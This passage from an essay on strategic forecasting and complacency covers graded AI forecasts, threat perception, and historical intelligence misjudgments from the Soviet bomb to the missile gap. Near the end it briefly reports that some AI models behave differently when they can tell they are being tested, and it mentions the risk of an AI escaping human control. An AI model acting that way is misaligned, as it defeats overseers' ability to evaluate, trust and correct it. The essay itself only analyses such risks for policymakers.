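| GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect |

Todd's two forecasts in the table were more optimistic than most. The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast in a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

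Todd attributes some of these errors to the straight-line mistake. He treated a rise in a test score from 2 to 4 per cent as equivalent to a rise from 10 to 12, but on a steady exponential trend it is equivalent to a rise from 10 to 20. This correction works only for low scores, because a score of 60 per cent cannot double. He also assumed that the faster progress seen since 2024 would partly fade.

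Todd's scores are good evidence that expertise in world affairs did not keep people from underestimating AI, but weaker evidence that people will underestimate it next year. Nearly all the forecasts cover the same 18 months, and many were wrong for the same reason, so they are closer to one error than to dozens of independent ones. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same people might all have looked too optimistic. Todd may also not be a neutral scorer, since he had publicly argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, although he reports his own misses frankly.

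The company leaders' record needs particular care because they see unreleased models and decide when to release them, so they can partly make their forecasts come true. They also profit from excitement about AI. Being nearly right about test scores does not show that they are right about superintelligence or military power. None of the groups was an intelligence service. Intelligence analysts might do better because they have secret evidence, or worse because of institutional habits.

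AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) offers evidence for the opposite view. It tracks some of the loudest public predictions about AI, and by mid-August only one of the five it had settled had come true. AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, as predicted, but it did not make radiologists obsolete or become smarter than any human by the end of that year. Five predictions chosen because they were loud are a tiny and unusual sample. The ledger also counts a prediction as a miss if its deadline passes, while Todd gives some credit if it comes true a year late. A warning that is off by a year would still be of some use to a state that needs seven years to build a defence.

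### Does power make states complacent?

In *The Damocles Delusion*, Pomeroy (2025) argues that people who feel their country is powerful rely more on gut feelings and existing beliefs, and that this makes them see more threats. This is nearly the opposite of the familiar account, in which successful great powers have been safe for so long that they stop looking for danger.

In 2021 he asked 880 adults in Beijing to imagine leading a country whose neighbour would have a nuclear bomb within six months. All of them read that the neighbour had a 10 per cent chance of eventually using its nuclear weapons against them. Some read that their own country was much more powerful and that an attack on the nuclear sites had a 90 per cent chance of success. The others read that the two countries were similar in power and that an attack had a 10 per cent chance of success. Those who imagined leading the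 more powerful country rated the threat about a quarter of a point higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was stronger among people who already thought that other countries often had aggressive intentions towards China.

He ran a similar experiment on 1,434 American adults in 2024, adding a group whose country was much weaker than its neighbour and whose attack would have a 5 per cent chance of success. The powerful group was more inclined than this weak group to think the neighbour had aggressive intentions, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale. They also thought the matter was more urgent and were more confident in their assessment. Their support for an attack was 1.21 points higher on a ten-point scale, which is less surprising because their attack was far more likely to work.

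The effects on perceived threat are small, and responses about an imaginary country may not reflect how governments judge real threats. Pomeroy therefore also studied real elites. In a 2020 survey of 245 influential people in Moscow, those who felt that Russian power had grown were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threatening or hostile. He also analysed 142 million words of American foreign policy documents from the Cold War, in which threat language was more closely associated with American strength than with weakness. These are correlations, and officials may exaggerate threats to get larger budgets. But together with the experiments, they make it hard to believe that power simply calms people. *Hawks Become Us*, based on five surveys in the United States, China and Russia, similarly links a feeling of national power to hawkish attitudes.

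Not all the research agrees. Pomeroy cites an earlier experiment by David Rousseau and Rocio Garcia-Retamero in which people on the stronger side perceived less military threat.

A government can be complacent and alarmed at the same time. Pomeroy told his respondents that the neighbour was building a bomb, so he measured how they reacted to a danger they had been told about, not whether they would notice an unfamiliar one. If power makes people rely on existing beliefs, the effect should depend on what those beliefs are. An American official who believes that China is hostile but cannot innovate might exaggerate China's aggressive intentions and underestimate its next AI model.

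Judgement may also depend on what responses are available. Pomeroy's powerful respondents had the option of an attack that would probably work, so they had little reason to convince themselves that the threat wasn't real. If a great power had no acceptable response to an AI threat, wishful thinking might outweigh the alarm.

### When the assumption is right

Most predicted revolutions arrive later than forecast, if at all. The forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 was wrong, and most of Todd's forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far. Even technologies that work take time to adopt, and the people predicting a revolution are often selling the technology. A government that reorganised its armed forces for every promised breakthrough would waste a great deal of money and frighten its neighbours.

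Exponential growth also cannot continue indefinitely. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that continued for five more years, companies would be adding almost a hundred times as much each quarter as they do now, and all of it would need funding and electricity.

The assumption that the present order will last is a sensible starting point for forecasting how fast ministries, armies and economies will change, but it has been a poor guide to how fast AI would improve at tasks with checkable answers. It is also easy to misuse as a reason not to prepare, because a forecast of no change can be right in 19 years out of 20 and still be wrong in the year when preparation matters most.

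### What can a government do about it?

Listing key assumptions is the easiest remedy. Before agreeing on an estimate, analysts write down what has to be true for it to hold and what evidence would prove it wrong. Before DeepSeek released R1, for example, writing down the assumption that a given number of chips always produces the same capability might have led someone to ask whether better algorithms could produce more. The exercise takes analysts' time and can become paperwork that nobody reads. It also works worst for assumptions so familiar that nobody thinks to list them.

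An independent red team can help counter both mirror-imaging and wishful thinking. It has no stake in the official estimate, and its job is to attack that estimate or argue as the rival would. But it uses scarce experts, and leaders soon learn to ignore a team that always disagrees. An independent team is also of little use without access to the evidence, which often comes with conditions. METR saw a great deal at Anthropic and could say when redactions affected its findings, but it could not publish the most informative evidence. A government's red team should be able to show its evidence to the people who decide.

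Governments can also agree early on tripwires, which are thresholds that trigger a set response, so that it is harder to explain away each small step later. Where to put them depends on the expected growth. Suppose the measure in the earlier example becomes dangerous at 16 and a defence takes a year to prepare. If the measure doubles every four months, the tripwire has to be at 2. A planner who expects it to gain one point every four months would put the tripwire at 13. If the measure was actually doubling, the government would then have only about five weeks to prepare the defence.

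A tripwire as low as 2 will cause false alarms, each of which costs money and makes officials less willing to act on the next. Measurement error makes this worse. With a four-month doubling time, an error by a factor of 2.3, the size ErnestScribbler considers, would set off the alarm almost five months early or late. It might be impossible to tell whether a system has crossed a threshold beyond the range of the test, such as 40 hours on METR's older set of tasks. A tripwire should therefore trigger steps that the government can reverse, such as an urgent review or extra protection for its networks, rather than an automatic attack or embargo, which would leave no chance to discover that the measurement was wrong.

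Governments can plan for the worst case without forecasting when it will happen. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that American policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those events might take. They want officials to prepare for a crisis caused by AI, even if those officials don't expect rapid progress, and to find practical steps to take now.

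Writing such a plan costs little, but acting as if the worst case were already true could use up a great deal of money needed for likelier dangers, and the rival might take the preparations as a threat. Officials who rehearse one frightening scenario may also overestimate its probability, but their judgement will probably be worse if they first consider it in a crisis. In another of Pomeroy's experiments, about a future confrontation over Taiwan, Americans under time pressure were more likely to see China as a serious threat and to believe that it had aggressive intentions.

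## How can a state be lulled into complacency?

A state is complacent if it prepares less for a danger than the available evidence warrants. A rival can cause this by behaving well, justifying its demands or hiding what it is doing. A state can also become complacent on its own, because the danger is distant, a response would be expensive or the last few warnings were wrong. Better intelligence can expose a deception, but it may not help much if a government already has the evidence and prefers not to act on it.

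### Reassurance from a rising power

A dominant power could hold back a challenger most easily while the challenger is still weak. *Power transition in process* (Duan, 2025) gives three reasons why it may fail to do so. It may not recognise the challenger, particularly if the challenger practises strategic accommodation, which means going along with the stronger state to reduce early hostility. It may take its dominance for granted and neglect the smaller states whose support it needs. Or a third country may ease the rivalry, as the Soviet Union did for China and the United States in the 1970s.

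Strategic accommodation is hard to detect because a weak state concedes only what it could not yet win anyway.

Goddard (2018) argues in *When Right Makes Might* that words can also reassure, even when the speaker gives up nothing by saying them. If a rising power seizes territory or breaks a treaty, the act seldom shows how much more that power wants, so other governments listen to the reasons it gives. They are more likely to let it go ahead if it appeals to rules they already accept. Bismarck, for instance, presented Prussia's invasion of Denmark in 1864 as a defence of existing treaties.

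Justifying demands by appealing to existing rules can signal restraint, because a state planning a major expansion has to prepare its own people for it. Leaders who praise the existing rules are not doing that, and they would find it awkward to change their story later. Such justifications also weaken the rival's critics abroad, who look hypocritical if they oppose a demand based on their own principles. A country that sees those principles as part of its identity may also be reassured when a rival invokes them.

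Goddard expects a rising power's reassurances to work under two conditions. The rising power must be able to address several audiences at once, so that the same speech calms foreigners and satisfies nationalists at home. The established power must also believe that the order it favours is under attack, because it will then be keener to hear that the rising power supports that order.

### Britain and Hitler's claims

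Until the Munich agreement of September 1938, Hitler justified dismantling the peace settlement with principles drawn from it. He said Germany wanted equality with other powers and self-determination for Germans outside its borders. Goddard counted the reasons German leaders gave. In speeches about sending troops into the Rhineland in 1936, about 43 per cent of these reasons appealed to equality and 20 per cent to self-determination. In the crisis over the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, 67 per cent appealed to self-determination.

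British officials knew that Germany was rearming and wanted more territory, but most thought its aims were limited. In 1936 E. H. Carr, then at the Foreign Office, suggested that Britain could accept a union of Germany and Austria if it came about through the League of Nations. During the Sudetenland crisis, Neville Chamberlain told his cabinet that the crucial question was whether Hitler really wanted racial unity and not the domination of Europe.

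Hitler's language also made it harder for those who distrusted him to argue for British defence. Ralph Wigram, a Foreign Office official who studied one of Hitler's speeches on rearmament in May 1935, thought it distorted the record by leaving things out, but he expected it to appeal to English opinion and weaken the case for defence. Winston Churchill took care to praise the League of Nations when he called for rearmament, but *The Times* still accused him of returning to the power politics that had led to war in 1914.

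After Munich, German leaders changed their justifications, now saying that Germany faced a threat to its existence and needed living space. These two arguments made up 90 per cent of the justifications that Goddard counted from then until the spring of 1939, while equality and self-determination made up less than 3 per cent. Goddard thinks Hitler wanted to prepare Germans for war and feared that a peaceful success had strengthened moderates at home. Within months Britain had expanded its bomber force, planned to send a substantial army to France and promised to support the French. Much of this came before German troops occupied Prague in March 1939, which historians often treat as the turning point.

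This sequence counts against the view that Britain was only buying time to rearm. The government had limited rearmament so as not to alarm Germany, and Britain's military position was worse after Munich than before. German speeches had changed, but the attacks on German Jews in November 1938 also horrified the British public, so Goddard's theory may not explain the whole shift.

*Roundtable XI-14* (Krebs, Edelstein and colleagues, 2020) contains further objections. Carla Norrlof argues that many British policymakers shared the Nazis' racist outlook and so did not see Nazism as a threat to world order. David Edelstein suspects that leaders who do not want to bear the burdens of a confrontation can interpret a rival's speeches in whatever way lets them avoid one.

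If Edelstein is right, Britain mostly lulled itself. That cannot be the whole explanation, because British leaders stopped finding the speeches reassuring when they changed, even though confronting Germany had not become any easier. The same thing happened briefly a week before Munich, when Hitler made demands at Godesberg that seemed to go beyond self-determination, and most of the cabinet was ready to reject them even if that meant war.

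### The Soviet biological weapons programme

A rival that cannot justify what it is doing may hide it. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to set up a large programme of its own, as Zilinskas (2016) describes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and then broke it for nearly two decades.

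The Biological Weapons Convention made cheating easy. Britain's draft provided for on-site verification and banned research, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a final text that did neither, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Other states could therefore infer little about Soviet intentions from the Soviet signature.

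The Soviet bioweapons programme used five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories with civilian cover. Some of the latter belonged to the Academy of Sciences or the health ministry, and others to Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that the full scale of the work became known only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

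The United States had an important clue much earlier. In April 1979, anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed 68 people, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American intelligence analysts suspected a military laboratory in the city. *Intelligence Assessment*, a secret document from Carter's presidency published by the Office of the Historian, put a high probability on an active weapons programme there. The State Department agreed that the accident pointed to weapons stocks but dissented because it saw too little evidence of current production.

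The CIA also consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, who doubted that an accidental release had caused the deaths, according to the National Security Archive. He later led the field research that showed an accidental release was the cause. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

The Soviet deception only partly succeeded. American analysts suspected one laboratory but did not know the size of the programme behind it, and the story about meat was plausible enough to keep experts arguing for years. Internal documents that Hoffman (2010) published show that Soviet leaders were still debating the cover-up in the last years of the Cold War, while rebuffing British and American protests.

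The US government may have made matters worse in the late 1960s by spreading disinformation that falsely implied it had a secret biological weapons programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call this a "horrendous mistake" in their history of the Soviet programme, because it may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises their argument. If they are right, the United States gave up these weapons without reassuring its rival.

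### Cooperation now, danger later

A government can see a possible threat clearly and still decide to deal with it later. Edelstein explains such decisions by leaders' time horizons, meaning how much weight they give to the distant future. The established power must choose whether to take on the burden of containing a rising state now or put it off, which he calls a now-or-later dilemma. The rising state faces a similar choice between pressing its claims now and waiting until it is stronger. If the established power cares mostly about the present and the rising state is willing to wait, both gain from cooperating.

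Two leaders can agree on the threat a rival poses and still respond differently because they discount the future at different rates. Suppose both believe there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival will turn hostile in 20 years and cost the state 1,000 units, an expected loss of 500. Containing the rival today would cost 150, including lost trade. A leader who discounts the future by 3 per cent a year values the expected loss at about 277 today and chooses containment. A leader who discounts it by 10 per cent a year values it at about 74 and prefers to trade.

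In The Page 99 Test (2017), Edelstein gives the example of Britain and Germany in the 1920s. Britain focused on its immediate economic problems rather than the threat Germany might pose later, and the two countries cooperated more than one might expect.

Edelstein sees the same pattern in American policy towards China. In *Competition with China and the Future of the Asian International Order* (2019), he writes that Washington was preoccupied with more immediate threats while China waited for its best days as a great power. After the attacks of September 2001, the main such threat was terrorism. The US military did hedge by preparing for a more aggressive China, according to Good Authority, but American trade helped pay for the Chinese build-up. In *Temporal Theory and US-China Relations*, Can (2022) argues that the policy ended when the reasons for it disappeared, as China became more assertive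 from the late 2000s and competed more with American industry, while other dangers faded.

A short time horizon can be reasonable. The gains from trade are real, the rival may stagnate, and a state that waits may learn more about the rival's intentions. But containment usually becomes harder as the rival grows, and a leader who plans to act later has to allow for that.

Another weakness of the theory is that it offers no way to measure a leader's time horizon, as the Modern War Institute points out in its review of Edelstein's book, *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*. Without such a measure, a scholar can explain any cooperation afterwards by saying that the leader must have been impatient. In Georgetown College's *Summer Reading* (2018), Edelstein leaves open whether a time horizon belongs to a state or to whoever leads it.

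### Divided governments

Some governments miss a threat altogether, and others recognise it but do too little. Schweller (2004), in *Unanswered Threats*, calls both underbalancing. Most balance-of-power theories expect a threatened state to arm or find allies, but Schweller argues that domestic politics often hinders this.

He considers four conditions, which E-International Relations' *Review* of his later book sets out. Leaders may disagree about whether there is a threat, or agree but be too busy fighting each other for power. Either problem makes a state less willing to respond. A divided society or a weak government makes it less able to respond, because the state struggles to raise taxes and soldiers. A weak government may also fear its own army.

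In Schweller's account, British leaders between the wars would not risk stability at home for greater security abroad, and Chamberlain's political success depended on a peaceful solution. France had deeper class and ideological divisions and a political system that produced indecisive leaders. Schweller's other main case is Paraguay's war against Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay from 1864 to 1870. Brazil and Argentina were too divided to respond properly to Paraguay's growing strength. A rival's inaction can also lull a rising power into complacency. Paraguay's leader, Francisco Solano López, assumed that Argentina was still as divided as it had been in the 1850s, and he lost the war.

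Goddard's evidence makes Schweller's account of Britain less convincing. She notes that Conservatives, Liberals and Labour all came to support confronting Germany within months of Munich, so their divisions cannot have been a fixed obstacle. Schweller could reply that agreement about the threat is one of his four conditions and that Britain had finally reached it. Testing that reply would require measuring this agreement separately from the policy it is supposed to explain.

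The review also objects that underbalancing is easy to diagnose in hindsight. Historians know that Hitler wanted war, but British ministers did not know this at the time. Records from the time can help to separate underbalancing from misjudgment. If officials wrote that their own response was inadequate, the state was underbalancing for domestic reasons. If they thought it was adequate, they had probably misjudged the threat.

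Leaders do not yet agree on how serious a problem AI poses, so even a stable and united government may struggle to settle on a response.

### False alarms and slow change

Warnings lose their effect if most of them turn out to be wrong. Suppose a rival makes a dangerous breakthrough in 2 per cent of years. An intelligence service detects 90 per cent of these breakthroughs but also raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other years. Over 1,000 years, there would be 20 breakthroughs, and the service would issue 18 correct warnings and 98 false alarms. Only about 16 per cent of its warnings would be right.

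A minister who has paid for five useless precautions may ignore the sixth warning. But a service exactly as good as it claimed would still give five false alarms in a row about 43 per cent of the time, so they are weak evidence against it. The sixth warning still has about a 16 per cent chance of being right, so if a breakthrough would cause a loss of 1,000 units and a precaution costs 60, the precaution is still worth buying. Twenty false alarms in a row would give the minister good reason to ask whether the service was worse than it claimed, because a service as good as it claimed would produce them only about 3 per cent of the time.

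A rival can create alarm fatigue on purpose. Egypt held repeated military exercises near the Suez Canal before it attacked Israel in October 1973. Israel had already gone on alert that spring for an attack that never came.

A rival that grows slowly can become much stronger without ever prompting a review. Suppose a government orders a review whenever a rival's strength grows by at least 5 per cent in a year, and the rival grows by 3 per cent every year. With no review ever held, the rival is about 34 per cent stronger after ten years and about twice as strong after 24.

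To avoid this, the government should compare the rival's current strength with a fixed starting point as well as with the year before. An alarm set at a total gain of 15 per cent would go off in the fifth year. The government should also measure the rival's strength relative to its own, because if both grow by 3 per cent a year the balance stays the same.

Rapid change can also escape notice if an analyst checks often enough. A measure of AI ability that doubles every four months, as METR's time horizon may now be doing, rises by about 19 per cent a month. An alarm set to go off at a monthly rise of 25 per cent would never do so, even though the measure would grow eightfold in a year.

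### China's "hide and bide" policy

The Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping advised his country to hide its capabilities and bide its time. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate* connects this advice to Edelstein's theory, because a rising power that waits encourages others to focus on the short term. But scholars disagree about what China was waiting for.

In *The Long Game* (2021), the political scientist Rush Doshi used Communist Party texts to argue that China had a long-term plan to displace the United States. On his reading, "hide and bide" was the first stage, in which China weakened American influence without provoking a response. As its leaders came to see the United States as weaker, they began to build a Chinese order, first in Asia and then more widely. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan reach almost the opposite conclusion in *What Does China Want?* (2025).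 They examined 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping, and found that China was a status quo power with limited, long-standing aims, concerned mainly with its borders, sovereignty and foreign trade.

Both sides can explain why China did little to challenge the United States while it was weak. A state that planned to displace the United States would wait until it was stronger, but a state with modest aims would also avoid provoking a much stronger one. Even proof that China held back because it was weak would not show how ambitious its aims were.

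China's greater assertiveness since the late 2000s is also ambiguous. Goddard reports the argument that China's claims in the South China Sea have not changed in substance, which suggests that it was pursuing the same aims with greater strength. She attributes the rise in tension after 2014 to more nationalist Chinese language and to American worries about the liberal order (Goddard 2020, *The Authors Respond*). Edelstein doubts that language was the problem and points to China's actions at sea.

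Internal documents from the 1990s describing a future Chinese-led order would support Doshi, and so would new territorial claims that expanded as China grew stronger. If China repeatedly passed up easy opportunities to gain influence far from its borders, that would support Kang, Wong and Chan. It would also help to know whether China slows its military buildup when American pressure eases, since a state that only wants to protect its borders would then have less reason to keep arming.

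Public speeches are weaker evidence, because a state planning to displace the United States would also deny it. But if Goddard is right that leaders must prepare their people for expansion, Xi's speeches to Chinese audiences should reveal more than his speeches to foreigners.

If an official treats friendly behaviour as proof of deceit, no evidence can refute his suspicion, and the other state has no way to show that it is harmless. Suppose he sees a 30 per cent chance that China has a plan for displacement. If China acts aggressively, he will raise his estimate to 60 per cent. If it acts peacefully, he will still raise it to 40 per cent, because a clever deceiver would act peacefully. But he already knows that his estimate will rise to at least 40 per cent, so he has no reason to start at 30. If aggressive behaviour makes a plan more likely, peaceful behaviour must make it at least slightly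 less likely.

### Complacency about AI

AI developers can unintentionally lull foreign governments into complacency by withholding their strongest models, as Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly do, even if their motive is safety. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to encourage secrecy, though they see less of it so far than in the nuclear arms race. A military AI programme might be easier to hide than Soviet bioweapons work was. Biopreparat's civilian purpose was a pretence, whereas an AI laboratory can do real commercial work with the same model that worries foreign governments.

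Judging China's aims for AI raises the "hide and bide" problem again. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. This apparent restraint could be its real policy or a way of avoiding attention. An American official who took each sign of Chinese restraint as further proof of a secret crash programme would make the mistake just described.

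The chip trade is a now-or-later dilemma. The US government has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Nvidia earns the money immediately, while any harm to American security would come later, from models that Chinese companies trained on the chips. Edelstein sees arms sales the same way. A respectable argument for selling is that China has less reason to make its own chips if it can buy American ones, but a leader with a short time horizon would find this argument persuasive even if it were wrong.

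Countries that use cheap Chinese open-weight models face a similar choice. The low cost of DeepSeek's V4-Pro in AISI's tests suggests that users save money immediately, while any dependence on Chinese developers would build up too slowly to cause alarm. Relying on a downloaded model is less dangerous than relying on a rented service, because the model keeps working if its developer turns hostile. But a country that had stopped building competitive models would still need someone else to supply the next one.

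Governments may also take a quiet period as proof that AI is safe. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records six speakers who see complacency or denial as an obstacle to safety, partly because there has been no catastrophe to learn from. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in making AGI follow human wishes could also cause complacency. They compare this with nuclear deterrence, which states treat as if it will work forever because it has worked so far, although it is almost certain to fail in the long run.

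If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would still be about 45 per cent. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore compatible with a risk that would make one almost certain over 500 years. It is still some evidence of safety, because a risk of 5 per cent a year would leave less than a 2 per cent chance of avoiding one for 80 years.

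The record for AI is much shorter and harder to use. Nuclear deterrence has changed slowly enough that experience from one decade is some guide to the next, but developers replace their best AI models every few months, and good behaviour by one model is weak evidence about a more capable successor. Some models also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. One speaker in *Why They Disagree* rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons altogether and thinks it encourages unjustified fatalism.

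Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This complacency would leave them unprepared for an AI that escaped human control, but it may also make them less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building superintelligence.

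## How well have states judged new technologies in the past?

A government can misjudge a new technology by missing a real threat or by raising a false alarm. Steps that make one error less likely usually make the other more likely, so the government has to decide which error would hurt it more.

### When is a threat likely enough to act on?

Suppose a response costs C and would avert a loss of L. If the probability of the threat is p, a government that does nothing has an expected loss of p × L. It should respond when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. With C = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is 5 per cent.

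A government that acts on a 5 per cent chance of a threat will find no threat about nineteen times in twenty, even though acting was sensible each time. So neither a false alarm nor a missed threat proves bad judgement. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among national security officials, gives the example of a general who sees a 70 per cent chance of winning a battle and then loses it. He may have judged badly or been unlucky, and only a record of many such judgements could show which.

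The rule applies only if the response always works. If it works half the time, the threshold doubles to 10 per cent. The rule also leaves out the chance that a response will provoke the rival. Suppose responding to a harmless rival has a 10 per cent chance of turning it into a threat, with the same loss of 20. The average loss from responding to a harmless rival is then 3 units instead of 1, and the threshold rises from 5 to about 14 per cent.

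### The German atomic project

German scientists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and the physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany was ahead. They knew how good German physics was and what Hitler would do with a bomb, but they knew almost nothing about the German project, which turned out to be small. Werner Heisenberg's team had not even achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction when the Americans captured him, although Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, writes that Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb.

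American intelligence eventually concluded that the Germans were well behind in developing an atomic bomb, and War on the Rocks counts the case as a success in its review of Vince Houghton's *The Nuclear Spies*. According to Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton credits the centralised intelligence effort under Leslie Groves, the general who ran the American bomb project. It also helped that Allied troops advancing across Europe could seize German papers and question German scientists, which no American agency could do in the Soviet Union.

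The early fear was exaggerated, but the threshold rule probably still justified the American project, because a German monopoly on the bomb would have been catastrophic. Soviet spies inside the project also collected information for a Soviet bomb, an effect that nobody had counted among the project's drawbacks.

### The Soviet bomb

In October 1946 the CIA's forerunner estimated that the Soviet Union would produce its first atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 CIA analysts had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb five days later. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), dated 20 September, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Steury observes that the forecasts had become more precise but less accurate.

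The analysts relied heavily on estimates of the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain controlled most of the world's known high-grade ore, and Western governments restricted exports of processing equipment. Pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had too little usable ore for a large programme. The analysts also based their estimates of Soviet progress on the pace of the American project. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviet Union had at best a small test reactor, like the one the Americans had in December 1942, and calculated that even at American speed it could not have a bomb before January 1950.

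Soviet scientists had advantages that the Americans had lacked. They knew a bomb would work, they could read the official American account of how it was made, and they had spies and German specialists.

A chemical engineer at a factory near Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, gave the Americans a much better clue. He reported that the factory was making extremely pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. So much pure calcium had no other plausible use. Steury reports calculations that the Soviet Union could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's figures, and shipping papers showed calcium going to a Soviet uranium plant.

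The analysts decided that the Soviet Union could not have enough ore for a programme of that size and kept their estimate. Most of them were scientists, and Steury suggests that they may have been uncomfortable with information from spies. The CIA office responsible was also busy with other subjects, and none of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. But it was right about a bigger question, consistently judging that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West.

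### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The agencies lowered their forecasts over the next two years, but these were still far too high. The table combines figures from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) with the revised estimate in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961).

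| Soviet ICBM launchers | Joint forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast, February 1960 | Joint estimate, September 1961 | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (current) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | 91 |

The February 1960 forecast depended on a guess about what Soviet leaders wanted. The United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1959) calculated how many missiles Soviet planners would need for purposes such as destroying American bomber bases, then assumed that the Soviet Union was building a force of roughly the size that would be useful to it. But Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were cumbersome, and wait for a better model.

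Some evidence suggested that the Soviet missile programme was slow. A panel of missile experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights by July 1959 but learned in August that there had been only 15. By February 1960 analysts had not identified a single launch site. Howard Stoertz, who reviewed the episode for the CIA in 1968, writes in the agency's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) that estimators refused to treat a lack of firm evidence of deployment as evidence that no missiles had been deployed.

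The estimators were right that the failure to find any launch sites was not conclusive, but they should have given it some weight. Suppose that 160 launchers would fill 20 sites, and that American intelligence had only a 10 per cent chance of spotting each site. The chance of missing all 20 would be about 12 per cent. It would be higher if the sites were clustered in regions that American aircraft had never photographed, so the estimators' caution was not absurd.

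Several parties also gained from high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that the Air Force, which consistently gave the highest forecasts, benefited as an institution from a large Soviet threat, and that John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

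But the same agencies were underestimating Soviet medium-range missiles, which threatened Europe, so bias towards alarm cannot explain all their errors. In 1960 they expected about 250 launchers, and the number eventually reached 709. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA estimator who wrote the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, calls this mistake mirror-imaging. American planners cared most about intercontinental weapons and assumed that Soviet planners did too, although NATO's nuclear forces were close to Soviet borders.

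New intelligence, including satellite photographs, ended the belief in a missile gap in September 1961. The United States was in fact ahead in missiles, and by then it had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. The Soviet Union then built up its own forces on a scale that American analysts failed to foresee. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* says they did not recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American deployments. The American build-up seems to have provoked the Soviet one, an effect that the threshold rule leaves out, although Soviet leaders might have built a large force anyway.

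American estimates then went from too high to too low. In 1964 the agencies forecast 400 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1970, and the actual number was 1,371. Garthoff traces the error partly to an assumption that the Soviet Union would be satisfied with enough missiles to deter an attack. He finds that assumption hard to understand, since the United States also wanted deterrence and had chosen to build more than 1,000 missiles.

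### Did Team B improve the estimates?

After a decade of low forecasts, a board of outside advisers to President Ford proposed that independent experts examine the same secret evidence as the government's analysts. George Bush, then head of the CIA, agreed in 1976. The outsiders, who became known as Team B, worked in three panels. Two studied technical questions, mainly missile accuracy and air defence, and the third studied Soviet objectives.

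The panel on objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, argued that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, and that official estimates were wrong to explain Soviet weapons in terms of American ideas about deterrence. The panel forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. The panel also expected a mobile missile-defence system that never appeared. When American intelligence found no sign that the Soviet Union could detect submarines by means other than sound, the panel considered this ominous, although evidence of such a capability would also have been grounds for alarm.

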